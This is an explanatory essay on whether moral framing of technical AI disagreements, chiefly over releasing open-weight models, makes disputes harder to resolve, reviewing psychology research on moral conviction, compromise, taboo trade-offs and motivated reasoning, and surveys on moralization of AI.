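# Does moral framing of technical disagreements make AI safety disputes harder to resolve?

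## What does it mean to frame a technical disagreement morally?

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about questions that look technical, such as how likely a catastrophe is, whether an algorithm treats groups of people unequally, and whether a company can safely let the public download its most capable model. They often use moral framing, which means presenting a claim in terms of right, wrong, harm, fairness or blame. Empirical framing means presenting the same matter as a question that evidence could answer, about what is true, what will happen or what causes what. One worry is that moral framing turns a solvable dispute into a lasting one. An opposite worry is that purely empirical talk hides the values people actually disagree about.

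People use both framings when they argue about open weights. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them has the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep theirs private and sell access. A company that releases open weights lets anyone download, run and modify the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that the company then loses control of it.

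An opponent of releasing a model that can find and exploit software flaws can state the case as a forecast that, if a company publishes the model, criminals will use it and successful attacks will become more common. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) made roughly this kind of claim about GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They judged that the model considerably increased what malicious hackers can do, and added that it could also help defenders.

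The opponent can also say that publishing the weights is reckless. Martin Mawyer, who runs a Christian advocacy group, used that word in December 2025 about Meta's promise to release its most powerful future systems openly. In *Open-Source AGI Fantasy Is Ending. Meta Just Proved It*, he also forecast that such a system could do harm on a global scale in the wrong hands.

Calling a release "reckless" adds to the forecast the claims that the company knew the risk was serious and lacked a good enough reason to take it. A count of attacks tests the forecast directly but is only weak evidence about these other claims. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still driven recklessly, and a year without attacks would likewise not show that the company had acted responsibly. Nor would a year of many attacks show that it had been reckless, if nobody could have foreseen them. Accepting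 the accusation also requires the company to admit fault, whereas accepting the forecast only requires it to change its plans. This plausibly makes people less willing to concede, but the wording alone cannot establish that it does.

In practice, the same text often combines technical and moral framing. Fasano and colleagues wrote of "lax" safeguards, which both describes a measurement and criticizes it. The 2023 call for a demonstration outside Meta's San Francisco office, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, predicted more dangerous capabilities in future models and demanded that Meta take responsibility for harms. Supporters of openness also combine the two. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI models, recalls in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that he accused people warning about open weights of "fear mongering" and, in the same sentence,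 credited them with "a falsifiable prediction". An open letter quoted in New America's *Responsible Use* called reliance on tight proprietary control "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

### Content, accusation and conviction

Complaints that a debate has become "too moral" can refer to quite different things, and it matters which.

Moral content is a premise about what is good or bad. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. That is a moral premise, and it need not imply anything about anyone's character, though Nolan took it as a jab at OpenAI and Anthropic. An argument about releasing models needs some premise of this sort, because data on attacks cannot determine how many attacks would be acceptable in exchange for spreading control of the technology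 more widely. People on opposite sides of a technical dispute can also share a moral premise. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree sharply about whether anyone can keep advanced AI under control, but both regard human extinction as unacceptable.

A moral accusation is a claim about an opponent's character or motives. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) separates such claims from factual ones in its list of criticisms that researchers on AI's present harms make of researchers on its catastrophic risks. It puts complaints such as assigning probabilities to disasters without evidence under "flawed empirical bases", and elitism, conflicts of interest and a corrupt ideology under "failures in integrity". An accusation may be true and relevant, since a financial interest is a reason to check someone's testimony more carefully. But it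 changes the subject from the technical claim to the person making it. A company with a motive to exaggerate the danger of its rivals' models can still be right about the danger.

Moral conviction is a person's sense that an opinion rests on their core beliefs about right and wrong. It comes in degrees, and psychologists measure it by asking people. Moral framing is a feature of a message, and it doesn't reliably show whether the writer holds a moral conviction, nor does the conviction reliably predict the framing. A researcher who thinks open release is plainly wrong can publish a table of attack rates without any moral language, and a lobbyist with no moral conviction on the issue can write "reckless" because the word spreads easily. Reading a lot of morally framed argument might cause moralization, the process by which an opinion gains moral conviction, but that causal claim needs its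 own evidence.

### The premises under a position

A heated sentence may rest on a forecast, and a cool one on a value that nobody has voiced. To find out what a dispute is about, one has to take the positions apart. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, offer a scheme for doing this, which they applied to interviews about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast. They treat an opinion as the conclusion of a chain of premises, and they sort the premises into five kinds:

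- A current fact is something the speaker believes true now. Yampolskiy holds that mathematical checking of software can approach certainty but never reach it.
- A forecast concerns what will be true later. LeCun expects that an AI system trying to manipulate people will have to deal with each person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart.
- A causal premise links one thing to its effect. LeCun thinks that such an assistant would block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.
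- A definition settles what a term covers. If "safety" refers only to the prevention of human extinction, then, as Bristow and colleagues observe, a biased policing algorithm is not a safety problem, even for the people it harms.
- A value says what is desirable. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They differ, among other things, over whether the change is desirable once one counts the damage to social stability.

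The case against open weights might run as follows. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model (a fact). The next models will be better at building attacks (a forecast). Wide access to them will help attackers more than defenders (a causal claim). A release counts as "safe" only if it adds nothing to what attackers can already do (a definition). The damage would outweigh the good of public access (a value judgment). Joshua Saxe, who favours wide release, disputes the causal claim. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, that they outnumber attackers and own far more computing hardware, and that the outcome depends on who adopts the tools fastest. Zuckerberg's point about concentrated power bears on the value judgment. Both reject the conclusion, but a critic who calls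 them both reckless hasn't identified where each disagrees with him.

Different premises also call for different remedies. Koçak and colleagues suggest that forecasts can shift as evidence comes in, that research and critical tests can narrow causal disagreements, and that definitions and values need translation, reframing or negotiation. In the case of Altman and Dalio, evidence could presumably settle whether AI's gains will spread or concentrate, but not what a society owes people who lose from a change that benefits the average person. The proposal is sensible, but the study only describes arguments and did not test any of the remedies.

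Measurement can answer part of the question of whether an open-weight model is safe to publish. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes how OpenAI researchers tested the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before its release. They trained it to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking, then compared the result with models already available to measure how much capability the release would add. Somebody still has to decide how much added capability is too much, and that decision has moral content even if the report sounds neutral. Such content is easy to miss because people often leave it unstated. In the podcast interviews, speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, a larger share than for any other kind of premise.

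### What would count as resolving the dispute

"Resolve" has at least three meanings here, and moral framing could help with one while hurting another.

The most demanding form of resolution is convergence, in which opposing estimates or beliefs move towards each other. Suppose one researcher thinks that open weights will double the number of serious cyberattacks and another expects no change. They converge if a year of data brings them to similar figures. Moral accusation might obstruct this by making an honest change of estimate look like an admission of guilt. It might also help, if a serious charge pushes people to collect data that nobody had bothered to collect.

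Compromise is agreement on what to do while beliefs still differ. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced it had reduced the hacking ability of its newest model and would still publish the weights. This was one firm's decision, not a negotiated settlement, but somebody who fears misuse and somebody who values openness could both accept it without changing their minds about the risk. Moral framing can put such compromises in danger because people may refuse to compromise with what they regard as wrongdoing. But a shared moral vocabulary can also hold together a coalition whose members would never agree on the probability of harm.

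The parties can also agree to let a procedure decide, such as a vote, a regulator's ruling or a citizens' assembly. The losers then comply even though they still think the decision was mistaken. This way of settling a dispute requires the least change in people's beliefs but the most willingness to lose. Bristow and colleagues list several experiments in public input on AI among their suggestions for bridging the field's divisions, along with empirical tests of contested claims and joint work on policy. Someone who sees one of the outcomes as morally wrong may not accept that any procedure could legitimately choose it, though moral pressure is also one way new procedures get created.

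A finding that moral wording makes people less willing to compromise would not show that it stops their forecasts from converging, or vice versa.

### Who is arguing

"AI safety" commonly refers to researchers worried about catastrophic risk, including that AI systems could escape human control and cause human extinction. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The label also covers much other research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 28 papers on catastrophic risk among 2,182 in AI safety, or 1.3%.

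AI ethics researchers focus on the harms that existing systems do, such as discrimination in hiring or policing. Their field grew out of older research on technology and society. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says it gained momentum when systems in real use began to produce visible harms. AI safety researchers tend to attribute problems to a badly specified goal, while AI ethics researchers tend to see a technology that reproduces existing injustice, and they ask whose interests it serves.

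A looser group wants faster development. Some of its members call themselves "effective accelerationists", or e/acc. Koçak and colleagues describe the wider camp of techno-optimists, or "boomers", as people who see AI as an extraordinary chance to improve human life. Company leaders with products to ship sometimes take their side. In August 2026, for example, Zuckerberg urged the American government to remove obstacles to open models.

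Belonging to a camp does not determine a person's position. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) wants to halt development of the most advanced AI for fear that it will become uncontainable, but says that this does not require a ban on open weights. The author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. Bristow and colleagues warn against treating safety and ethics as two opposed camps, since many people belong to both or neither.

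The two research fields also quarrel in print less than their reputation suggests. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score about 3,500 papers by how they deal with the other field. Only 32 fell into "radical confrontation", meaning direct efforts to discredit the other side, the category closest to moral accusation. Some 95.4% fell into "disengagement", but that category doesn't distinguish papers whose authors refuse to engage from papers on narrow technical problems that have no reason to mention the other field. Still, these results suggest that moral accusation in research papers is not the main thing keeping the fields apart. If accusation does damage, it is more likely to do so in newsletters, open letters and social media, where few people have counted it.

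### The missing experiment

The question is whether moral framing of technical disagreements about AI makes them less likely to be resolved, in any of the three senses. A direct test would be to randomly assign AI researchers who disagree to discuss the same question in either moral or empirical terms, then measure whether their estimates move closer together. No published experiment appears to have done this.

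The available evidence covers only parts of the problem. Psychologists have studied moral conviction and moral wording, but mostly among members of the public and on political issues, and AI researchers may or may not react similarly. Analyses of recorded arguments, such as the podcast study, show where positions diverge but don't change how anyone frames them. Some forecasters have also tried adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree settle the questions or tests beforehand. Koçak and colleagues note that one such effort on AI risk took months and produced little convergence. That effort had no comparison group arguing in moral terms. Observing real disputes also leaves cause and effect unclear, because blame may have caused the deadlock or may have begun only after the arguments had failed.

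## What changes when people hold an opinion as a moral conviction?

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studies moral conviction by asking people about it directly. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews this research and lists the usual questions. Researchers name an issue, such as abortion or gun control, and ask people how much their feelings about it are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions" and how much they are based on "fundamental questions of right and wrong". Sometimes they also ask how much those feelings are based on moral principles. People answer on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much".

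The alternative is for researchers to decide in advance which issues are moral, but this divides issues more neatly than people do. Political scientists have often counted abortion as moral and the economy as not. In *No Compromise*, his political science dissertation, Ryan (2014) found that some Americans held moral convictions about reforming Social Security, the public pension system, while others had none about stem cell research. A person's broader values don't settle the matter either. *Values in Context*, which reports five studies with 3,327 people, suggests that caring about a value such as authority may predict which side someone takes better than it predicts whether they hold that position as a moral conviction. So the subject of a dispute about AI is a poor guide to whether the people in it hold moral convictions. Someone arguing about software flaws may have a strong one even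 when someone arguing about racial bias has none.

Moral conviction also differs from feeling strongly. *Opposing torture* (Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka, 2012) gives the example of a person who detests the idea of eating insects and cares a good deal about never doing it, but doesn't think it immoral. In its sample of students who opposed torture, moral conviction correlated at 0.53 with how important the issue was to them and at 0.47 with how certain they felt. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) The overlap is large, so a good study has to check that moral conviction predicts something that importance and certainty do not. Moral conviction also overlaps with religious conviction, but a meta-analysis by Skitka, Hanson and Washburn most supported the view that the two are distinct.

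### Preference, convention and moral imperative

The domain theory of attitudes, which Skitka developed from earlier work on how children distinguish between types of rules, sorts opinions by how they feel to the person who holds them. A preference is a matter of taste, and people readily tolerate other people's tastes. A convention is a rule that holds because a group or authority has adopted it. For example, Americans think driving on the left is wrong at home but fine in Britain. A moral imperative seems to its holder to apply everywhere, whatever the local rules are.

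Opinions about open weights could fall into any of these domains. A programmer may just like working with models she can modify. An employee may think weights should stay private because that is company policy, and would think otherwise at a company with a different policy. An activist may think releasing a dangerous model is wrong even where the law allows it. They can all argue about the same release without noticing that each is treating it as a different kind of question.

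Opinions can also move from one domain to another. Over the last 50 or 60 years, many people who once saw smoking as a preference came to see it as a moral issue. The theory predicts that after such a change, people will experience their opinion as objectively true, feel obliged to act on it, keep it even when authorities and peers oppose it, and find disagreement harder to tolerate.

### A position that feels like a fact

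The prediction about objective truth has good support. Morgan and Skitka (2020) asked people to rate their moral conviction on issues including gun control, immigration and capital punishment, as well as how objectively true they thought their positions were and how far they thought those positions applied to everyone. Skitka and colleagues report that a meta-analysis of 21 issues across three studies found a correlation of 0.50 between conviction and perceived objectivity, and of 0.44 between conviction and perceived universality. These correlations are large for this kind of research, but differences in conviction account for only about a quarter of the differences in perceived objectivity. According to *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others*, people also treat beliefs about bad acts as more objective than other moral beliefs, so "publishing this model is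 wrong" may feel more like a fact than "sharing knowledge is good" does.

In technical disputes, this could lead people to mistake a difference in values for a factual error. Someone who experiences their whole position on open weights as fact, including the value judgment in it, may keep giving data on attacks to an opponent whose real objection is to concentrated power. The surveys did not test for this, and people trained to separate evidence from values may be less prone to it.

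### Authorities, procedures and peers

In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the US Supreme Court upheld states' power to legalize physician-assisted suicide. Skitka and other researchers had measured people's views of the Court before the ruling, and afterwards asked them whether they thought the decision was fair and whether they accepted it. The best predictor of their answers was the strength of their moral conviction about assisted suicide, which mattered more than how legitimate they had thought the Court was before the ruling. Opponents with strong convictions thought the ruling was unfair and not binding, while supporters with strong convictions thought it was fair and binding. Researchers later found the same pattern after the Court's decision on same-sex marriage.

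Giving people a say in the decision doesn't seem to help much either. In an experiment by Bauman and Skitka, a group decided how to divide a donation to a charity whose aims agreed or conflicted with the participant's position on abortion, and only some participants had a say. Participants thought it fairer to have a say. But when their position on abortion was a strong moral conviction, only the charity's aims affected whether they thought the outcome was fair.

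People can also disagree about the procedure itself. In *Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Bauman and Sargis (2005) asked discussion groups to find a procedure for settling a contested issue. When members disagreed about the issue, stronger moral conviction went with less goodwill, less cooperation and more trouble finding any procedure the group could accept. They also found that people with stronger convictions were less willing to have someone who disagreed with them as a friend, or even as the owner of a shop they used, and placed their chairs farther from such a person. These effects remained after the researchers accounted for how extreme, important and certain the opinions were.

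If AI researchers react the same way, handing disputes to a regulator or a citizens' assembly is less likely to resolve them than it seems. A regulator's reputation for fairness might do little to make the losing side accept a ruling on open weights. Social distance also makes convergence harder, because two researchers who avoid each other's workshops will not hear each other's best arguments. But scientists already work under procedures they rarely negotiate from scratch, such as peer review and replication, and accepting a familiar procedure may be easier than inventing one during a dispute.

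The evidence on peer pressure is more mixed than the theory suggests. Aramovich and colleagues studied 163 students who had said in an earlier questionnaire that they opposed torturing suspected terrorists. Each student sat at a computer that appeared to be linked to four other people, who did not exist, and expected to have a discussion with them later. The program displayed the four invented opinions one at a time. Either all four supported torture, or three supported it and one slightly opposed it. The student always answered last, then gave an opinion again in private.

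Students with stronger moral convictions kept more of their opposition, even after the researchers accounted for certainty, importance and religious conviction. But on a scale from −3 (strong opposition) to +3 (strong support), the average opinion went from −2.28 to −0.20, and 80% of the students expressed less opposition than before. Their private answers were almost identical to their public ones, so they were not merely being polite. The simple correlation between moral conviction and the opinion given to the group was only −0.21. The study had no comparison group facing peers who opposed torture, so part of the drop in opposition may have had other causes. Still, the results suggest that moral convictions can move within minutes in response to strangers' opinions, without new evidence.

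Luttrell and Togans (2021) followed people over time and found that opinions with a moral basis tended to last longer, though this depended on the topic.

### Refusing a deal

Political scientists have studied the effect on compromise most closely. In one study in Ryan's dissertation, 217 students and 472 online workers gave their opinions on five issues, including Social Security, same-sex marriage and American troops in Afghanistan. They then rated a specific compromise on each issue, such as combining some higher taxes with some lower benefits for Social Security.

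Ryan compared each person's answers across the five issues, which helps separate the effect of moral conviction from general inflexibility. *The roots of intolerance and opposition to compromise* presents evidence that a general tendency to think in absolutes leads people both to reject disagreement and to punish politicians who make deals. But that tendency can't explain why the same person accepts a compromise on pensions and refuses one on marriage. In Ryan's data, people were less willing to compromise on the issues they moralized more. On an approval scale from 0 to 1, answers at the lowest and highest possible levels of conviction differed by about 0.15 among the students and 0.12 among the online workers. The difference associated with having an extreme opinion was somewhat larger (0.19 and 0.20), and being personally affected by the issue made no detectable difference.

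In another of his studies, a national survey, people could receive up to four dollars, but only if a political group on the other side of the Social Security debate received money too. When the group was the conservative Tea Party Patriots, 65% of people refused the money so that the group would get none. When it was a progressive group, 44% did. This shows how readily people give up money to obstruct an opponent, but it is weaker evidence about moral conviction, which predicted refusal only at the edge of statistical significance, while extreme opinions predicted it clearly. *No Compromise* (Ryan, 2017), a later article, reports three studies and concludes that moralized opinions lead people to oppose compromises, punish politicians who make them and give up material gains, on both economic and non-economic issues.

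Delton, DeScioli and Ryan (2020), in *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations*, found a similar pattern in three experiments in which people bargained over policies for real payoffs. Those with stronger moral convictions bargained more aggressively. The researchers controlled the bargaining but did not assign the convictions, which participants already held.

Moonshot AI, for example, decided to weaken its new model's hacking ability but still publish the weights. This gives part of what he wants to a critic who objects to open weights because of the expected number of attacks. But a critic with a moral conviction that publishing such models is wrong may see the decision only as a lesser wrong, and may be unwilling to endorse it.

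### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

Some people go further and hold a protected value, also called a sacred value, which they refuse to exchange for money or other ordinary goods. A person can hold a fairly strong moral conviction and still accept some trades, but people with a protected value object to the trade itself. Ryan describes an experiment in which people could open a dam to save twenty species of fish from extinction, but doing so would wipe out two others. Many refused because they did not want to cause the death of any species.

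The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for exchanging a sacred value for an ordinary one. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues told people about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a child's life-saving transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs. People condemned him if he chose the other needs. Even when he saved the child, they thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time than if he decided quickly. Tetlock calls a choice between two sacred values a "tragic trade-off". When the administrator had to choose which of two children to save, people thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time.

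Risk analysis often involves taboo trade-offs. An economist who asks how much growth would justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction is weighing lives against money, and some listeners may condemn her for doing the calculation, whatever answer she reaches. That would make disputes about AI harder to settle, because any decision to build or release a powerful system accepts some level of risk, even if people cannot discuss that level openly. The hospital study also suggests a remedy. The economist could compare the lives that AI might save through better medicine with the lives it might endanger. Her listeners may find this easier to consider, provided that it describes the choice honestly and does not hide the fact that money is involved.

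Offering people something in return for a concession can make a dispute worse. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, presented Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students with hypothetical peace deals, varying the terms at random to isolate their effects. Some deals required people to give up a sacred claim, for example to land. Among those who held the claim sacred, adding a material benefit to such a deal increased anger and support for violence, while having the other side also give up something sacred reduced both.

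An AI company that offers grants to its moral critics could plausibly provoke a mild version of this reaction, and might do better to admit a past mistake, although researchers arguing over model weights are in a very different situation from people in a violent conflict over land. On the other hand, Skitka and colleagues mention hints from a study of attitudes to natural resource use that moral convictions weaken when they conflict with people's financial interests. Many AI researchers have large financial interests in the companies they work for, so this effect could also occur in AI disputes.

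### The price of changing one's mind

Other people's reactions can also make a moral position harder to abandon. In *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017) had people read about leaders who changed their position on an issue after defending the old one on either moral or practical grounds. Across fifteen studies, people judged the leaders who had taken a moral stand to be more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support, and did not see them as more courageous. Even people who agreed with the new position tended to react this way.

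The penalty depended on the grounds the leaders stated, and readers could not see what the leaders privately felt. So a researcher could face the same penalty for using moral language about an opinion she holds loosely.

Suppose she wrote that a company was reckless to release its model weights, and two years later there have been few attacks. She can easily lower her forecast, since forecasters are often wrong. But to withdraw the word "reckless", she has to admit that she may have accused people unfairly, and her readers may call her a hypocrite. That gives her a reason to look for attacks the data missed, or to say the company was lucky. Either might be true, so it is hard for others, and perhaps for her, to tell whether she is only defending her accusation.

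She can still keep the principle that nobody should expose the public to serious danger without good reason, and say that this release turned out to be less dangerous than she thought. This is much easier if she originally stated her forecast separately from the principle. Her colleagues may also be more forgiving than the public is of politicians, because scientists are supposed to change their minds when the evidence changes. Lambert's essay asking whether he was wrong about open models shows that some people are willing to risk questioning their own position publicly, though it doesn't show that the risk is small.

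### From voters to researchers

Most of these studies measured moral conviction rather than creating it, so the direction of cause is uncertain, and it is too early to conclude that conviction will keep AI researchers apart. Skitka and colleagues describe a study of the 2012 US presidential election in which stronger conviction about the candidates early in the campaign predicted stronger emotions later, and emotions also predicted later changes in conviction. Experiments that vary wording, such as those in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, come closer to showing cause.

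Much of the evidence is also self-reported. Exceptions include the seating and bargaining studies and an experiment by Mullen and Nadler (2008), in which people read about a legal decision and then received a pen to fill in a questionnaire. They were more likely to steal the pen if the decision went against their moral convictions.

A bigger problem is that the participants were mostly students and members of the public answering questions about politics. Skitka and colleagues say it is an open question whether moral conviction works the same way outside politics. The findings may apply fairly well to the dispute over open weights, which is partly political. They may apply less well to a narrow question, such as whether a particular test detects deception in a model, because researchers share methods and can check each other's work.

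For technical disputes, the most important distinction is between refusing to compromise and refusing to learn. Ryan asked people whether they approved of a deal, but he did not test whether new figures changed their estimates of how long the pension fund would last. A researcher could reject every proposed deal on open weights and still revise her forecast of attacks each time new data appeared. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether moral conviction also brings consequence insensitivity, meaning that people hold to an opinion whatever the risks and benefits turn out to be.

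### What moral conviction is good for

The same studies show why a field might want to keep moral conviction, because people who hold an opinion as a moral conviction do more about it. A meta-analysis of 21 data sets, covering 40 issues and 39,085 cases, found that stronger moral conviction was associated with more voting and activism, equally on the left and the right. In Hungary, people with stronger convictions about the refugee crisis were more likely to volunteer in camps and collect donations. Morgan (2011) studied three campus disputes, including a strike by graduate assistants, and found that a sense of obligation, rather than a belief that acting would work, explained the link between conviction and the intention to act. A sense of obligation is useful where each person's contribution is small and success is doubtful, as in much unpaid work on AI risk and algorithmic bias.

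Independence from authority and peers is also valuable when they are wrong. An engineer whose managers tell her to hide a dangerous test result should refuse, and she is probably more likely to do so if she has a strong moral conviction about it. In the torture study, students with stronger convictions kept more of their opposition when everyone else in the group seemed to support torture.

Moral conviction strengthens people's resolve whether or not they are right, and it can make them less careful about how they get their way. In experiments by Skitka and Houston (2001), people read about a defendant who was either executed after a fair trial or killed by vigilantes before his trial. Those who were sure he was guilty thought his death equally fair in both cases. Later studies found that people also tolerate lying when it serves an outcome they think is morally right. An AI researcher convinced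 that a release would be catastrophic might therefore forgive an ally's exaggerated risk estimate, and a researcher convinced that openness is a moral duty might forgive an understated one.

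## Does moral conviction make people discount evidence, and are researchers exempt?

In May 2015, the Nebraska legislature banned the death penalty over the governor's veto. Supporters of the ban argued that executions were immoral and failed to deter crime, while the governor argued that they were consistent with his Catholic faith and kept the public safe. *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, uses the case to illustrate a common pattern in which each side believes that both morality and the facts support it. Few people argue that a practice is wrong but effective, or right but ineffective. Yet whether executions are wrong in themselves is a separate question from whether they deter murder, so the answers need not match.

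Liu and colleagues think the answers match because people find it uncomfortable to believe that a wrong act has good results. Gut moral reactions are hard to change, so people tend to change their beliefs about the results instead. Someone who feels it is wrong to push a large man in front of a runaway trolley, even to save several people, can ease the discomfort by doubting that his body would stop the trolley.

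The same could happen in the dispute over open weights. Someone who feels that publishing a powerful model is wrong may come to expect many attacks and little benefit to defenders, while someone who feels that withholding it is wrong may come to expect the opposite. Each would sincerely describe the disagreement as factual and think the other was ignoring the facts.

### Which comes first?

Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, looked for this pattern in a survey of more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching high school students about condoms. They asked how wrong each practice was regardless of its consequences, along with factual questions such as how well the death penalty deters crime and how often courts convict innocent people. On all four issues, the more inherently wrong people thought a practice was, the more harm and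 the less benefit they expected from it. This link was stronger among people with stronger moral convictions, among conservatives, and among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the issue.

This could be ordinary reasoning. People may think the death penalty is wrong because they believe it kills innocent people and prevents no crime, and they may find it hard to set those beliefs aside when a survey asks them to. So Liu and Ditto also ran an experiment to try to change the moral judgment alone. They measured people's moral and factual beliefs about capital punishment before and after they read one of two essays. One essay argued that the death penalty is inherently moral and the other that it is inherently immoral, and neither mentioned costs or benefits. People who read that it was immoral came to think executions were more likely to kill innocent people and less likely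 to prevent crime. People who read the other essay moved the opposite way.

This is good evidence that a moral judgment can cause a factual belief, but weaker evidence that moral judgments make people discount evidence, because the essays gave readers no new data to discount. The essays may also have reminded readers of practical arguments they already knew, such as stories of wrongful convictions.

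A study by Ames and Lee (2015), which Liu and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing how people weigh evidence. Participants all read the same account of an interrogation that foiled a terrorist plot, in which the suspect gave up some information under coercion and some without it. Those who thought harsh interrogation was morally acceptable rated the coerced information as more valuable than the rest. Since the account was the same for everyone, the difference lay in how they interpreted it. But Ames and Lee measured people's moral views rather than assigning them, so something else about these people could explain the result.

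In *Motivated Political Reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck ran a larger experiment with a nationally representative sample of 1,500 Americans and also found that moral values influenced beliefs about facts. The effect worked through people's existing political leanings, so it pushed the two sides' factual beliefs further apart. People did not distort their beliefs when given a financial incentive to do so. This suggests that an AI researcher's values could bias her forecasts more than her salary does, although a payment in an online experiment is hardly comparable to shares in an AI company.

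People may not regard this as a mistake. *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things that the evidence did not support, such as a friend's innocence. Someone who thinks about AI this way might feel it is irresponsible to believe the risk of catastrophe is low. It is sensible to take precautions against a disaster even when the evidence for it is weak, but the need for precautions is no reason to think the disaster is more likely.

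### "No matter how great the benefits"

The evidence so far concerns what people believe about consequences. Other psychologists have asked whether consequences affect people's opinions at all. The standard measure of insensitivity to consequences comes from research on protected values, and its best-known use is in a survey about food.

In the summer of 2013, Scott, Inbar and Rozin asked Americans whether they agreed with several statements about genetically engineering plants and animals (*Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, 2016). The researchers classed people as absolute opponents if they rejected the statement "I do not oppose this" and agreed that genetic engineering should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 64% opposed genetic engineering, and 71% of those opponents, or nearly half of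 the 803, were absolute.

Inbar, Scott and Rozin later surveyed 1,599 people in the United States, France and Germany for *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (2025). In each country, most opponents were insensitive to consequences by this measure, including 93.1% in France and 87.4% in Germany.

### Moral opposition to using AI

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues applied this approach to AI in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper with four studies. The first covered 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. It found that headlines moralized AI about as much as they did genetically modified food and vaccines, and that moralization surged after the launch of products such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. This study measured journalists' framing, not readers' moral convictions.

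The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Few people opposed AI outright, but most of those who did said their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. An early version of the paper reported this majority for AI art, AI companions and legal AI, but not for the fourth application it covered. Absolute opponents were far rarer than in the American survey on genetically modified food, where they made up nearly half of all respondents.

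People who moralized one use of AI also tended to moralize others. For example, someone who moralized AI art was likely to moralize AI in legal work, although the two have quite different risks and benefits. In the researchers' statistical models, a single underlying factor best accounted for how much people moralized AI. The researchers take this as a sign of a general moral feeling about AI. The pattern counts against the idea that people assess each application separately on its merits. But a general distrust of technology companies could also produce it, and such distrust might rest on evidence about how those companies behave.

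In the last study, which tested behaviour, people from the earlier surveys did a grading task in which they could use AI and would benefit from it. Those who had moralized AI more in the surveys, in some cases more than a year and a half before, used it less. Each increase of one standard deviation in moralization, roughly the gap between an average person and someone who scores higher than five out of six people, was associated with a 42% drop in AI use. This suggests that people meant their survey answers. But moralization may not have caused the drop, because people who moralize AI may also have less practice with it or trust its grading less.

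Turning down the AI also doesn't show that someone misjudged the evidence. A vegetarian who refuses a free steak may know that it tastes good. Like Ryan's national survey, the grading study measured whether people would give up a benefit for their opinion, not whether they would accept good evidence that the AI graded accurately.

The paper is also about the use of AI products, not technical disputes about safety. Someone who refuses to use a chatbot may have no opinion about whether a test can detect deception in a model, and a safety researcher who thinks AI could cause human extinction may use it all day to write code. The results therefore suggest how some of the public might respond to a debate about AI, but they provide little evidence about the people who debate the technical questions.

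### What does "my view would not change" mean?

In a pilot study of 355 online workers, Scott and colleagues found some support for the idea that people who give this answer have closed minds. Some workers rated ten arguments in favour of genetically modified food before answering the questions about absolute opposition, and the rest rated them afterwards. Two of the arguments described very large benefits, such as preventing blindness caused by vitamin A deficiency. Of those who saw the arguments first, 29% were absolute opponents, compared with 35% of the others. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, though a study of this size could easily have missed a modest effect.

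The answer may also express a considered principle. Most people would say that child prostitution should be illegal however great its benefits, and nobody would call them closed-minded for it. An opponent of AI companions might similarly have considered the consequences and still believe that it is wrong to sell people imitation love, even if it makes them happier. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello herself accepts that a moral objection of this kind to AI could be reasonable, and then asks whether it is.

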